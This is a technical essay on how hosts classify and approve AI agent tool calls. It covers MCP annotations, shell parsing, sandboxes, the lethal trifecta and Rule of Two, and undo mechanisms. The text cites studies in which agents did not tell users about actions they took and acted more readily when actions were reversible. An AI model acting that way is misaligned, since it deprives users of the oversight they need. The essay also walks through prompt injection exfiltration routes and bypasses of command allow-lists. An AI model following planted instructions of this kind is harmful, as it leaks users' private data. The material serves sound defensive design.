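A call's arguments don't always identify its target. An MCP server that needs to keep something open between calls, such as a database transaction, can give the model an identifier to pass back each time. The MCP guidance favours opaque identifiers, because people are tempted to parse or guess identifiers that have a readable structure. That is sound security advice, but a host that receives only `"connection": "c_81f2"` can't determine whether the call targets a production database or a test copy.

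### One label per tool or one label per call

Let c(t, a, s) be the tier that a call needs, where t is the tool, a is the arguments, and s is the state of everything the call touches. Tiers are ordered from lenient to strict, so we can take a maximum over them, even though the classes have no single order.

A label on the tool has to hold for every call, so it must be the strictest tier that any call could need:

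L(t) = max c(t, a, s), over all arguments a and all states s

A label on a single call can use that call's actual arguments. The host may not know the state, so it takes the maximum over K, the set of states it can't rule out:

L(t, a, K) = max c(t, a, s), over all states s in K

For `git reset --hard`, K at first includes states with and without uncommitted changes, so the host has to ask for approval. If the host checks and finds no uncommitted changes, only harmless states remain and the call can run. Each new fact removes states from K, so accurate information can lower the tier but never raise it. A host that can't learn anything about the target must assume the worst case for those arguments.

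Taken literally, the formula for L(t) assigns a high tier to almost every tool that writes, because even `edit_file` could overwrite the only copy of a signed contract. In practice, a tool's author has to assume a typical environment without having seen the one where the tool will run, so the label is partly a guess about other people's backups and databases.

Labelling each call has a different weakness: the state can change between the check and the execution. Suppose the host finds no uncommitted changes at 14:00, the user saves an hour's edits at 14:04, and the agent runs `git reset --hard` at 14:05. The edits are lost even though the check was correct when the host made it. HTTP addresses this problem with conditional requests, in which the client includes an identifier for the version it last saw and the server refuses the change if the current version is different. A tool author can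 build the same test into a tool, so that an approval covers only the state that somebody checked.

### Counting the prompts

In another invented example, the office assistant gains a tool called `manage_records`, which can read, change or delete customer records in a test copy or in the production database. The company wants to approve deletions from production and nothing else. The assistant makes 400 calls in a month:

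| Action | Test copy | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Change | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Delete | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The number of prompts depends on what the label takes into account.

| Basis of the label | Prompts | Unnecessary prompts | Production deletions without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's most common use (reading) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The tool's worst case | 400 | 390 | 0 |
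| The action | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| The action and the database | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with some failed checks | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Checking the action removes 360 prompts, and looking up the database removes 30 more. The host needs the lookup only for the 40 deletions, because the other actions run freely in either database. In the last row, the lookup returns no result for three test deletions, so the host asks for approval. The lookup also identifies one production database as a test copy, because an administrator redirected the connection just after the check. Compared with checking the action alone, this lookup removes 28 prompts but lets one production deletion through. A company with hourly backups might accept that, but one without backups probably shouldn't.

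The company could get similar results by splitting the tool. Separate tools for reading, changing and deleting would produce 40 prompts with fixed labels. Separate deletion tools for the two databases, each with a connection that nobody can redirect, would reduce that to 10 without a lookup. MCP also lets a server list different tools depending on the credentials the host presents, so the server can hide the production tools from an agent with a login for the test copy.

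Splitting a tool gives the model more tools to choose from, and it works only when the targets are few and stable. It doesn't account for a repository that its owner may later make public, and it is hard to apply to a shell, where one tool accepts thousands of commands.

### Annotations computed at run time

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that MCP servers label individual calls. Before calling a tool, the host would send a new request, `tools/resolve`, with the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with annotations adjusted to those arguments. In the proposal's example, a `manage_files` tool must be annotated as destructive because it can delete files, but when the host sends `tools/resolve` for a call whose action is "read", the server returns annotations that mark the call as read-only and not destructive. Hosts that don't send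 the request would still have the fixed annotations, which describe the worst case.

The main benefit is fewer dialogs. Morrow adds that models tend to avoid tools labelled destructive, so a worst-case label can discourage even harmless uses. Permissions have the same problem. GitHub's server can't set different requirements for different calls of one tool, so it has to request access to private repositories even from users who only want public data. The first draft returned only annotations, but a reviewer worried that separate preliminary checks for permissions and costs would be added later, so the revised version returns the whole definition, which can be extended to cover both.

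HTTP once had a similar feature. *The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) defined a header that let a server mark a particular request as safe to repeat, so that a browser could repeat a harmless POST more smoothly. The specification now has "historic" status.

The MCP proposal gained a sponsor in early 2026 and became a draft. One reviewer, who liked it overall, asked what a host should do if the returned definition required different arguments from those the host had just sent. The reviewer also asked when a host could skip the request, and Morrow replied that it could whenever it wasn't going to prompt the user anyway. In April 2026, the charter of MCP's tool annotations group still listed run-time annotations as an open question, and the July 2026 revision of the standard kept annotations in the tool's definition.

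Run-time annotations would help most when the server is trustworthy and has accurate information about its own state. A database server can usually determine whether it holds production data, and it could use that information to annotate each deletion. But the annotation describes the state at the time of the request, which may change before the call executes. A malicious server can also mislabel a single call as easily as a whole tool, and selective mislabeling is harder to catch in testing.

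The proposal doesn't protect against leaking the arguments to the server. If an injected instruction has led the agent to put a contract into a search query, the host sends the contract to the server when it checks with the server whether the search is safe. For such reads, the host has to inspect the arguments itself before sending anything.

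## Shells, browsers and other tools that span several classes

A host can check an argument such as `"amount_eur": 840` against a simple rule, but this is much harder when the argument is itself a program. A shell runs text commands on a computer, and a single command can list a folder, email a contract or erase a disk. Code interpreters, which run programs in languages such as Python, and SQL consoles, which run database queries, are just as flexible. NIST describes code execution as "plausibly unlimited" unless the developer constrains it. No single consequence class fits these general-purpose tools, and labelling them by their worst case would make the host ask for approval before every folder listing.

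A call to a browser or computer-use tool, which lets an agent operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, may contain only a click at a certain position. The click could open a menu or submit a payment, depending on what the screen shows at that moment. A shell command gives the host some text to analyse, but for a click the host has to find out what is under the pointer.

### Composite tools

A composite tool also does several things, but its author fixes the possible steps in advance and so can give it one label. That label should be at least as strict as the most serious step requires, even if that step is optional. For example, `merge_and_deploy` merges a code change into a project's main version and then releases that version to customers. The team can reverse the merge, but customers may use a faulty release before anyone notices, so the whole call needs the approval rule for deployment.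 If the tool sometimes deletes the old version's data, it needs the rule for deletion.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) list a tool's effects instead of assigning it to one class. They estimate the effects of a sequence of calls as the union of each call's effects, so a tool that spends money and publishes a post is listed with both. A union counts identical effects only once, so two payments of 500 euros would look like one. They therefore track amounts separately against a budget. A composite tool may likewise need a stricter tier than any of its steps alone.

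### Matching commands against lists

A common approach for shells is to parse the command into parts using the shell's grammar and compare each part with lists of commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits commands at operators such as `&&`, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeds, and `|`, which passes one command's output to the next. The whole line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or a built-in list of read-only commands. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user.

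OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar system for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex splits a simple chain of plain-word commands, checks each command and applies the strictest result to the whole chain. It treats a script with variables, wildcards or loops as a single call.

The program's name is often not enough to classify a call. `find` normally searches for files, but its `-delete` option removes them, so Claude Code treats `find` as read-only except when that option is present, when it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a rule that allows only the `view` and `list` subcommands of a GitHub tool for handling proposed code changes.

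Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, points out that approving and refusing commands require different kinds of parsing. The host has to interpret a command exactly as the shell will in order to approve it, but its check for refusals should catch anything that might be dangerous. A host can use a strict parser for approvals and a permissive one for refusals, though this leads to more prompts for odd but harmless commands.

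If the parsing is exact and the lists are right, a command that runs without a prompt uses only programs and options that someone has judged harmless. Both conditions are hard to meet. Testers have bypassed read-only command lists, and Joshi's own software failed the paper's test of exact parsing. Anthropic warns that a rule that denies a command covers the form of that command its model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

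### Treating a chain as one action

Checking each step separately can miss what the steps do together. Claude Code asks for approval before running some pairs of read-only commands because the first can change what the second does. Anthropic instructs the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to judge a whole chain joined with `&&` as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script's contents too.

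Classifying a chain of commands as a whole prevents a harmless first step from getting a dangerous chain approved. But if the user refuses a chain because of a deletion at the end, the harmless tests at the beginning don't run either. An agent can also spread the same steps over several calls, so the reviewer needs the session's history as well as the current command. A simple parser can only give the chain the tier of its strictest part, so a person or a model has to recognise effects that the commands have only in combination.

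### Three commands, step by step

Suppose the office assistant gains a shell and proposes these commands:

```
grep -r Halden invoices
grep -rl draft invoices | xargs rm
python tidy.py
```

The first command searches the invoices folder for the word "Halden". It has one part and doesn't write its output to a file. `grep` is on the read-only list, and `-r` only extends the search to subfolders. The command is a read and can run without a prompt.

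The second command has two parts, separated by `|`. The left part lists the files that contain the word "draft", which is a read. The right part passes their names to `rm`, which deletes them. A command takes the class of its strictest part, so this one belongs in the destroy class. The approval prompt can't show which files will be deleted, because the search hasn't run yet. The assistant could run the search first and then ask for approval to delete the files it found.

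The third has one part and no operators, like the first, but `python` is an interpreter, so the command's effects depend on what is in `tidy.py`. The script could sort a list or delete every invoice. The host can't rule out any of the five classes from the command alone, so it has to ask the user, examine the script or confine it.

### Rice's theorem

Examining the script often works. If a ten-line script only adds up invoice totals, a host may be able to confirm that it doesn't write anything. But no method works for every script. Rice's theorem, from 1951, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. The original theorem covers the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version for actions that programs take while running, such as writing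 to a file.

To see why, take any program M and any input w, and build a new program Q with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w without changing any files.
2. If M finishes, delete the customer database.

Q deletes the database if and only if M finishes. A parser that could always tell whether Q deletes anything could therefore always tell whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so such a parser can't exist.

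*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so certifying the program as safe would prove the conjecture. Running the program in isolation could reveal a violation, but a million uneventful steps would not show that the next one is safe. A time limit makes the question decidable, though in the worst case the checker has to run the program for almost the whole limit.

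*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes that analysing an agent's programs can't govern them if the agent may use an unrestricted programming language, and argues that every approximate check has false negatives, false positives or both. This is a good reason not to promise a perfect parser, but parsers are still useful. A host can avoid false negatives by asking for approval of every script it can't analyse, though this means more prompts. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that most hard cases are deliberately built to be hard, so the theorem matters most when the agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

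### The rules users write for themselves

Users can remove the extra prompts by writing their own allow rules. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow rule by hand. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad in practice. If all three figures are shares of active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule had effectively stopped classifying shell commands. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

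These figures show that a careful parser may protect few users if a single rule can switch it off. They don't show how often a broad rule led to harm, and they describe only one company's product. Anthropic published them while arguing for its automatic classifier. Auto mode ignores the broad rules it recognises, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them will always be incomplete.

A host can also offer narrower rules. When a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, the part that needed approval.

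### Splitting the tool

A developer can replace some uses of the shell with narrow tools. A tool that only reads files takes a path as its argument, so it can be classified without analysing a program. Claude Code's auto mode lets file reads and searches run freely, allows edits inside the project, and sends most shell commands to the classifier.

The labels are reliable only for calls that go through the narrow tools. If the shell is still available, the agent can do the same things through it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule blocks its file tools from reading a file but doesn't stop a Python script from opening it. The research system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a similar gap. It provides separate tools for reading and searching alongside a shell with allow and deny lists, but it doesn't track which files the shell changes.

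Removing the shell closes this gap, and an office assistant may never need one. A coding agent, however, usually needs to run tests, which are programs it may have just edited.

### Confining the tool

An operating system can refuse a write when a program attempts it, without predicting beforehand whether the program will write, which avoids the problem in Rice's theorem. A sandbox works this way, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that its restrictions also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts. By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands write only in the project's workspace and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

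Confinement can replace much of the classification. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox with similar limits reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Each restriction rules out some effects and leaves others:

| Restriction | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only folder | Changing or deleting its files | Sending their contents elsewhere |
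| Folder that allows writing but not deletion | Deleting its files | Overwriting them |
| No network access | Sending emails or making online payments | Deleting local files |
| Read-only database login | Changing or deleting records | Reading private records |

These guarantees hold only if the restriction covers every way of reaching the resource. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code notes that the sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in tool for reading files, which needs its own permission rules.

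Allowing a network destination can also permit more than the designer intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own service. A security report to the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload because the service was on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic then added a check that the request used the session's own credentials.

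Some tasks, such as installing software from the internet, need more access than the sandbox gives. For these, the host still has to classify the command to decide whether to run it outside the sandbox.

### Governing effects

Wei and Xiong propose granting permission for effects instead of tools. A grant might allow the agent to read the quarter's receipts and send a summary to Alice. Each call has an "effect contract", a signed list of everything the call could do, and the system permits the call only if the whole list falls within the grant. In symbols, if E is the set of effects that actually occur, K the contract and G the grant, the system needs

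E ⊆ K ⊆ G

Before each call, the system checks that the call's contract K is within the grant G (K ⊆ G). If the actual effects E of every call also stay within its contract (E ⊆ K), and no effect can bypass the check, nothing outside the grant can happen. Suppose one of the receipts contains a planted instruction to copy Bob. The contract for an email to Bob includes disclosure to Bob, which the grant doesn't cover, so the system refuses the call even though the agent is allowed to use the email tool.

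An accurate contract for an unconfined shell would have to list almost every possible effect, and no sensible grant would cover them all. A sandbox can shorten the contract by making some effects impossible. Sandboxes and grants therefore work well together, since the sandbox limits what a command can do and the grant determines whether the remaining effects are acceptable for the task.

The weak point is E ⊆ K. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that people have to assemble contracts for outside services from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee without warning. They have specified the system but not yet measured how it performs in use.

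## Combinations of tools that are riskier than each tool alone

Even an accurate list of one call's effects leaves out what earlier calls have put into the model's context. Suppose the office assistant gains two read tools, `read_web_page` and `search_email`, which searches the user's mailbox. `send_email` is a communicate call, and the company lets it run without a preview because most messages are routine. All three classifications are correct, but if a web page contains planted instructions and the mailbox contains salary figures, the assistant may email the salaries to a stranger. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool called `search_emails` isn't safe or dangerous on its own because its risk depends on the agent's other tools.

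### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. It counts any text or image that an attacker could control as untrusted content, and any web request, even one that only loads an image, as a way to send data out.

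Researchers had reported the problem in more than a dozen products by then, and the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the product's way of sending data out. No vendor can do that when a user combines tools from several companies, as MCP encourages. Willison therefore advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that rate is inadequate in web security.

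The outward channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove. In June 2026, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The mode uses fixed rules to limit ChatGPT's outbound network requests, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security recommends it only for people at elevated risk because it reduces functionality somewhat.

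### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. It borrows its form from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code. In Meta's version, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
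- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context, the agent must have supervision, either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's example designs each give up or restrict one property. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking or deposit. A research assistant can send requests to any website, so its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent can change production systems, so its developers filter what it reads by who wrote it. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it can start on the open web and later gain access to internal systems, as long as it then loses the ability to communicate for the rest of the session.

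| Session | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a web page, searches private email, sends a message outside | Avoid | Needs supervision |
| Reads a web page, deletes a production database | Not covered | Needs supervision |
| Reads a web page, edits files in an isolated test copy | Not covered | Allowed |
| Reads only trusted files, emails a private contract to a customer | Not covered | Allowed |

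### What critics say the rules miss

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that his trifecta covers only data theft, and he praises Meta for adding changes of state. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because untrusted input can do harm through any tool that changes something, even if the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can change only systems that don't matter to the user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

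Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection for the production database, since deleting it requires access to a sensitive system. But the reply depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". If a company decides that its shared calendar isn't sensitive, a planted instruction could cause an agent to empty the calendar without breaking the rule.

Neither rule covers the last row of the table, where the assistant could send the contract to the wrong customer with no attacker involved. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve, so a session rule can supplement the ordinary rules for each class but not replace them.

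When all three properties are present, Willison tells users to remove one, while Meta accepts approval as a substitute. Approval gives little protection if people click through it, which Meta concedes they may do and most reviewers in Anthropic's experiment did. Removing a property is safer where the task allows it. Approval is more useful when prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

Both rules assume that models can't reliably resist prompt injection. In the October 2025 study that Willison discusses, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. But in a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to run agents without access to anything that could cause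 harm. If results like Anthropic's hold up against attackers who adapt, session rules will matter less for coding agents with such protection, but many hosts run other models without a classifier.

### A rule for the whole session

A host can enforce either idea by keeping a record of the session. Give each tool t a set of properties P(t), chosen from "private", "untrusted" and "outward". Let S₀ be the properties present when the session starts, and let t₁ to tₙ be the tools called so far, including the call the agent now proposes. The session's properties are the union

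Sₙ = S₀ ∪ P(t₁) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)

The forbidden set is F = {private, untrusted, outward}. The host asks for approval if F ⊆ Sₙ and the proposed call is itself outward. Without the second condition, the host would also ask before every mailbox search once F ⊆ Sₙ, though a search sends nothing to an attacker. For the Rule of Two, "outward" becomes "changes state or communicates". This check can only raise a call's tier, so a payment that always needs approval still needs it.

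In this example, each tool has one property. `search_email` is private, `read_web_page` is untrusted and `send_email` is outward. The simplest check is based on which tools the user has installed. Together, these three have every property in F from the start, so the host prompts the user before every email.

The second check counts only the tools the agent has used. After a mailbox search, the session is {private}. If the agent sends an email next, the session becomes {private, outward} and the email goes out without a prompt. If the agent reads a web page before sending the email, the email completes the set and the host prompts for approval.

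In a hypothetical month, the assistant has 100 sessions. It ends each session by sending one email, and calls each of its other tools at most once per session.

| Tools used before the email | Sessions | Prompts, installed tools | Prompts, used tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| `search_email` | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| `read_web_page` | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 10 |

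Checking which tools the agent has used removes 90 approval prompts. Under these labels, none of those 90 emails could have leaked private data on a stranger's instructions.

### The labels decide the number of prompts

Giving each tool only one property understates the risk. Anybody can send the user an email, so `search_email` is untrusted as well as private. The address of a web page can carry data, so `read_web_page` is outward as well as untrusted. With these fuller labels, the 40 sessions that only search the mailbox also need a prompt, which brings the total to 50 prompts. If the agent searches the mailbox first in 6 of the 10 sessions that use both tools, those 6 page requests also need prompts, because each is an outward call in a session that already has the other two properties. The total is then 56. The check on installed tools requires even more prompts, 130, because it now also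 covers all 30 page reads.

A designer can reduce the number of prompts by restricting the tools. If `read_web_page` opens only addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned, it is much harder to use for sending data, so the designer can drop its outward label, which leaves 50 prompts. If `search_email` also returns only messages from trusted senders, the total falls back to 10. Neither restriction is perfect. For example, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.

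Outward channels are easy to overlook. In a May 2026 case described by Willison, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could load images from outside websites, so sending one was an outward call.

The starting set S₀ should account for anything the model has read before the first call, such as an attached document or memories saved from earlier sessions. If the host starts with an empty set, it misses any private or untrusted text in those sources. The host can safely reset the set for a new session only if it also clears the context.

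Within a session, the union of properties never shrinks. Approving one email doesn't remove the planted text from the context, so the next email needs approval too. A long session will probably accumulate all three properties, after which every outward call needs approval. Starting a new session for each task reduces the number of approval prompts.

### Kirin, a precedent from Android

The check on installed tools resembles one for phone apps. Android apps request permissions, such as access to the microphone or the internet, and many harmless apps need one or the other. Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel built Kirin (*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*, 2009), a service that rejected apps at installation if they requested a dangerous combination of permissions. One rule rejected any app that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could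 eavesdrop on calls and send out the recordings.

In a test on 311 of the most popular apps in the Android Market, Kirin's combination rules flagged only ten, or about 3%. Five of the ten had functions dangerous enough to justify extreme caution. The other five were false alarms, because they had reasonable uses for their permissions. The study doesn't give a false-negative rate, since nobody knew how many of the other 301 apps were dangerous.

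Kirin judged each app by itself. An agent host that checked each server by itself would miss combinations spread over several servers.

### How common risky combinations are

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the trifecta's three capabilities in 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. They flagged 5,666 tools based on their descriptions, then confirmed 1,062 (8.7% of the total) by running them. Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Some had more than one capability.

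Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, but only two had all three capabilities. Based on the published counts, ten servers drawn at random would together have all three about one time in five. People don't choose servers at random, though, and anyone setting up an office assistant is likely to want both email and web search. The 8.7% is probably too low, because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers couldn't set up.

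*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools for security flaws, including those that arise only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. The researchers' software produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned such sequences. The researchers then tried to reproduce the 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Zha and colleagues |
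|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,360 | 10,121 |
| Tools | 12,230 | 90,200 |
| What they counted | Tools with a trifecta capability | Reports of security flaws |
| Checked by running | Flagged tools | 150 reports from 100 servers |
| Confirmed | 1,062 of 5,666 (19%) | 124 of 150 (83%) |
| Confirmed chains | Not counted across the collection | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool of each chain, they couldn't reproduce any of the harmful effects. This is good evidence that reviewing the last tool by itself would have missed the problem.

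Nine servers in 100 is a rough estimate, with a range of about 5% to 16% from sampling error alone. It is also a minimum for the sample, because the researchers confirmed 27 chains instead of 19 when they switched off the software's filters, although they had to check 96 reports to find them. Zha and colleagues warn against treating the 8,422 reports as a count of real flaws. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of those reports but none of the 20 in the sample, so the 95% confirmation rate may not hold for large servers. The study also leaves out chains across servers, which matter most to someone who combines tools from different sources.

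### Labels that would let hosts apply the rule

MCP's existing annotations provide only part of the information a session rule needs, because `openWorldHint` merges two of the three properties and no annotation marks access to private data. A host could still block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, but it would need another source to identify which tools access that data.

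Model Context Protocol quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested three labels for tools: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate` (able to send data out). Once a session has taken in untrusted content, the host would block any action that could send data out, or require explicit approval for it. In a similar idea from Meta, each tool call declares its Rule of Two configuration.

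As of early 2026, none of the formal proposals had become part of the standard. GitHub and OpenAI drafted the trust and sensitivity proposal in response to gaps they had found while running MCP in production. A second draft proposes a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Three smaller proposals, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage. The maintainers favour annotations that help a host assess combinations of tools. They were still discussing whether to label a tool's results as well as its definition. Labels on results would suit `search_email`, which may return a newsletter in one call and a payroll file in the next.

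Hosts also need a rule for tools without labels. The cautious rule is to assume that an unlabelled tool has all three properties, but then a single call to one completes the forbidden set, and every later outward call needs approval. Because so many servers are still unannotated, a host that followed this rule today would lose most of the benefit of tracking which tools the agent has used.

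## Lowering a call's tier by making its effects recoverable

Session rules can only raise a call's tier, but a designer can lower it by making sure that someone can undo the call's effects. In the hypothetical month from the first section, the office assistant makes 200 edits, and 4 of them are bad. If each approval takes the user 15 seconds, approving every edit takes 50 minutes. If restoring a document takes 5 minutes, repairing the 4 bad edits takes only 20 minutes. But if one of those documents has no earlier version and the user needs three hours to rewrite it, the repairs take 3 hours and 15 minutes. The comparison also assumes that somebody notices the bad edits.

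### Checking results instead of requests

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind for agents in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code or call beforehand. Their execution engine, GoEX, lets users undo actions and, where no undo exists, uses damage confinement to limit what the agent can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank.

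GoEX can keep versions of files in Git. It can also hold a database transaction open until the user accepts or reverses it, though other users may have to wait. Alternatively, a language model writes a reverse action, and GoEX tries the action and its reverse in an isolated container. The model also writes the test, so a single misunderstanding could make both the reverse action and the test wrong. For web services, GoEX records whether each reverse call worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". One failure may be acceptable for a Slack message but not for a wire transfer.

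Users can review an action afterwards only if they know it happened. In one setting tested in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 11 of the 12 agents that took a reversible action told the user about it in at most half of those runs. In another, 4 of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. The host should therefore notify the user from its own log instead of relying on the agent to mention the action.

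### Means of recovery

| Means | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Keeps successive versions of files | Covers only the files it tracks |
| Snapshot | Copies the state before the call | Restoring it can erase later work |
| Soft deletion | Hides an item and removes it later | The retention period ends |
| Dry run | Previews the effect | Undoes nothing |
| Delayed sending | Holds a message for a while | Useless once the message has left |
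| Expiring hold | Reserves something without buying it | The provider has to offer it |
| Compensation | Cancels an effect with a second action | May leave fees, records or reactions |

Version control can fail to undo all of an agent's changes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) replayed failed agent runs and tried to reverse them. After Git's restore command, a median of 73 file differences remained, partly because Git ignores files it doesn't track, and the task could not resume in any of 15 trials. A Git reset that also deleted untracked files let the task resume in 12 of the 15, but failed in the case where the agent had changed file permissions.

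A snapshot has the opposite problem, because it can restore too much. In Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a second writer changed a file after the agent's edit, and restoring the snapshot erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A merge preserved that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they overlapped. In a similar Git test, a colleague committed a version after the agent's. The usual undo command then removed the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

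If a service has no soft deletion, the host can sometimes imitate it. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of an email before deleting the original. They also want more services to offer dry runs, as some cloud platforms do. A dry run can improve an approval prompt, for instance by listing the files a command would delete, but it doesn't make the effect recoverable.

Delayed sending lets the user review several messages at once. The office assistant could queue routine emails until 17:00 and show the user one list instead of asking about each one. Purchases can similarly start as holds that expire unless confirmed. According to Restate, which makes software for long-running workflows, services that reserve first and confirm later usually cancel an unconfirmed reservation after a timeout. If the agent crashes before confirming, the reservation is then cancelled without anyone having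 to act.

### Compensation and sagas

Compensation comes from database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that it wouldn't tie up the database and delay shorter transactions. Other work can run between the steps. Either every step succeeds or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the partial result. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains that a compensation semantically undoes a step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. A refund, for example, leaves two entries on the bank statement and perhaps a fee.

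*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a case where compensation isn't enough. An agent has a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but they total 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros even if the hotel refunds the full 700.

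A spending limit on each call wouldn't help, because both bookings are under 1,500 euros. Price quotes would help, since the host could add them up before the agent bought anything. The agent could also place an expiring hold on the flight and let it lapse after discovering the problem. Another option is for the host to leave the irreversible step until last. If the agent books the hotel first, only 800 euros remain, so the host can refuse the flight and cancel the hotel.

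*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blocks calls that have no adequate undo. It scores a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step, so one irreversible step reduces the score to zero. In customer-service tests, blocking calls that scored below 0.8 improved the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest gains came from weaker models booking flights, while stronger models often did worse. Users sometimes want something irreversible, so when a call has no undo, it is better to ask for approval than to block it.

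### What happened and what the host knows

A host can't sensibly compensate for a payment unless it knows whether the payment happened. Trofimov and Novikov's effect-history model therefore records external effects separately from what the host knows about them. The history includes each attempt, external effect and compensation, and which effects depend on others. It also includes what the host has observed about each attempt ("confirmed", "failed" or "unknown") and whether the task ended in a commit, meaning that the host accepted it as complete, or an abort. The execution is safe if the surviving effects are consistent with that ending.

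Suppose the host sends the 840-euro payment to Halden Print and the connection times out. The host's observation is then "unknown", whether or not the money moved.

| Host's response | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | Halden Print receives 1,680 euros | The invoice is paid |
| Continue as if paid | The invoice is paid | The assistant tells the supplier about a payment that never happened |
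| Issue a refund | The money comes back | Someone refunds a payment that never happened |
| Abandon the task | The payment survives | Nothing has changed |

No response gives the right result in both columns. In the model, an unconditional refund is an error even if the payment went through, because the host issued it without knowing whether there was anything to refund. A refund tool can avoid this error by looking up the payment and acting only if it finds one, even if the host never learns the outcome.

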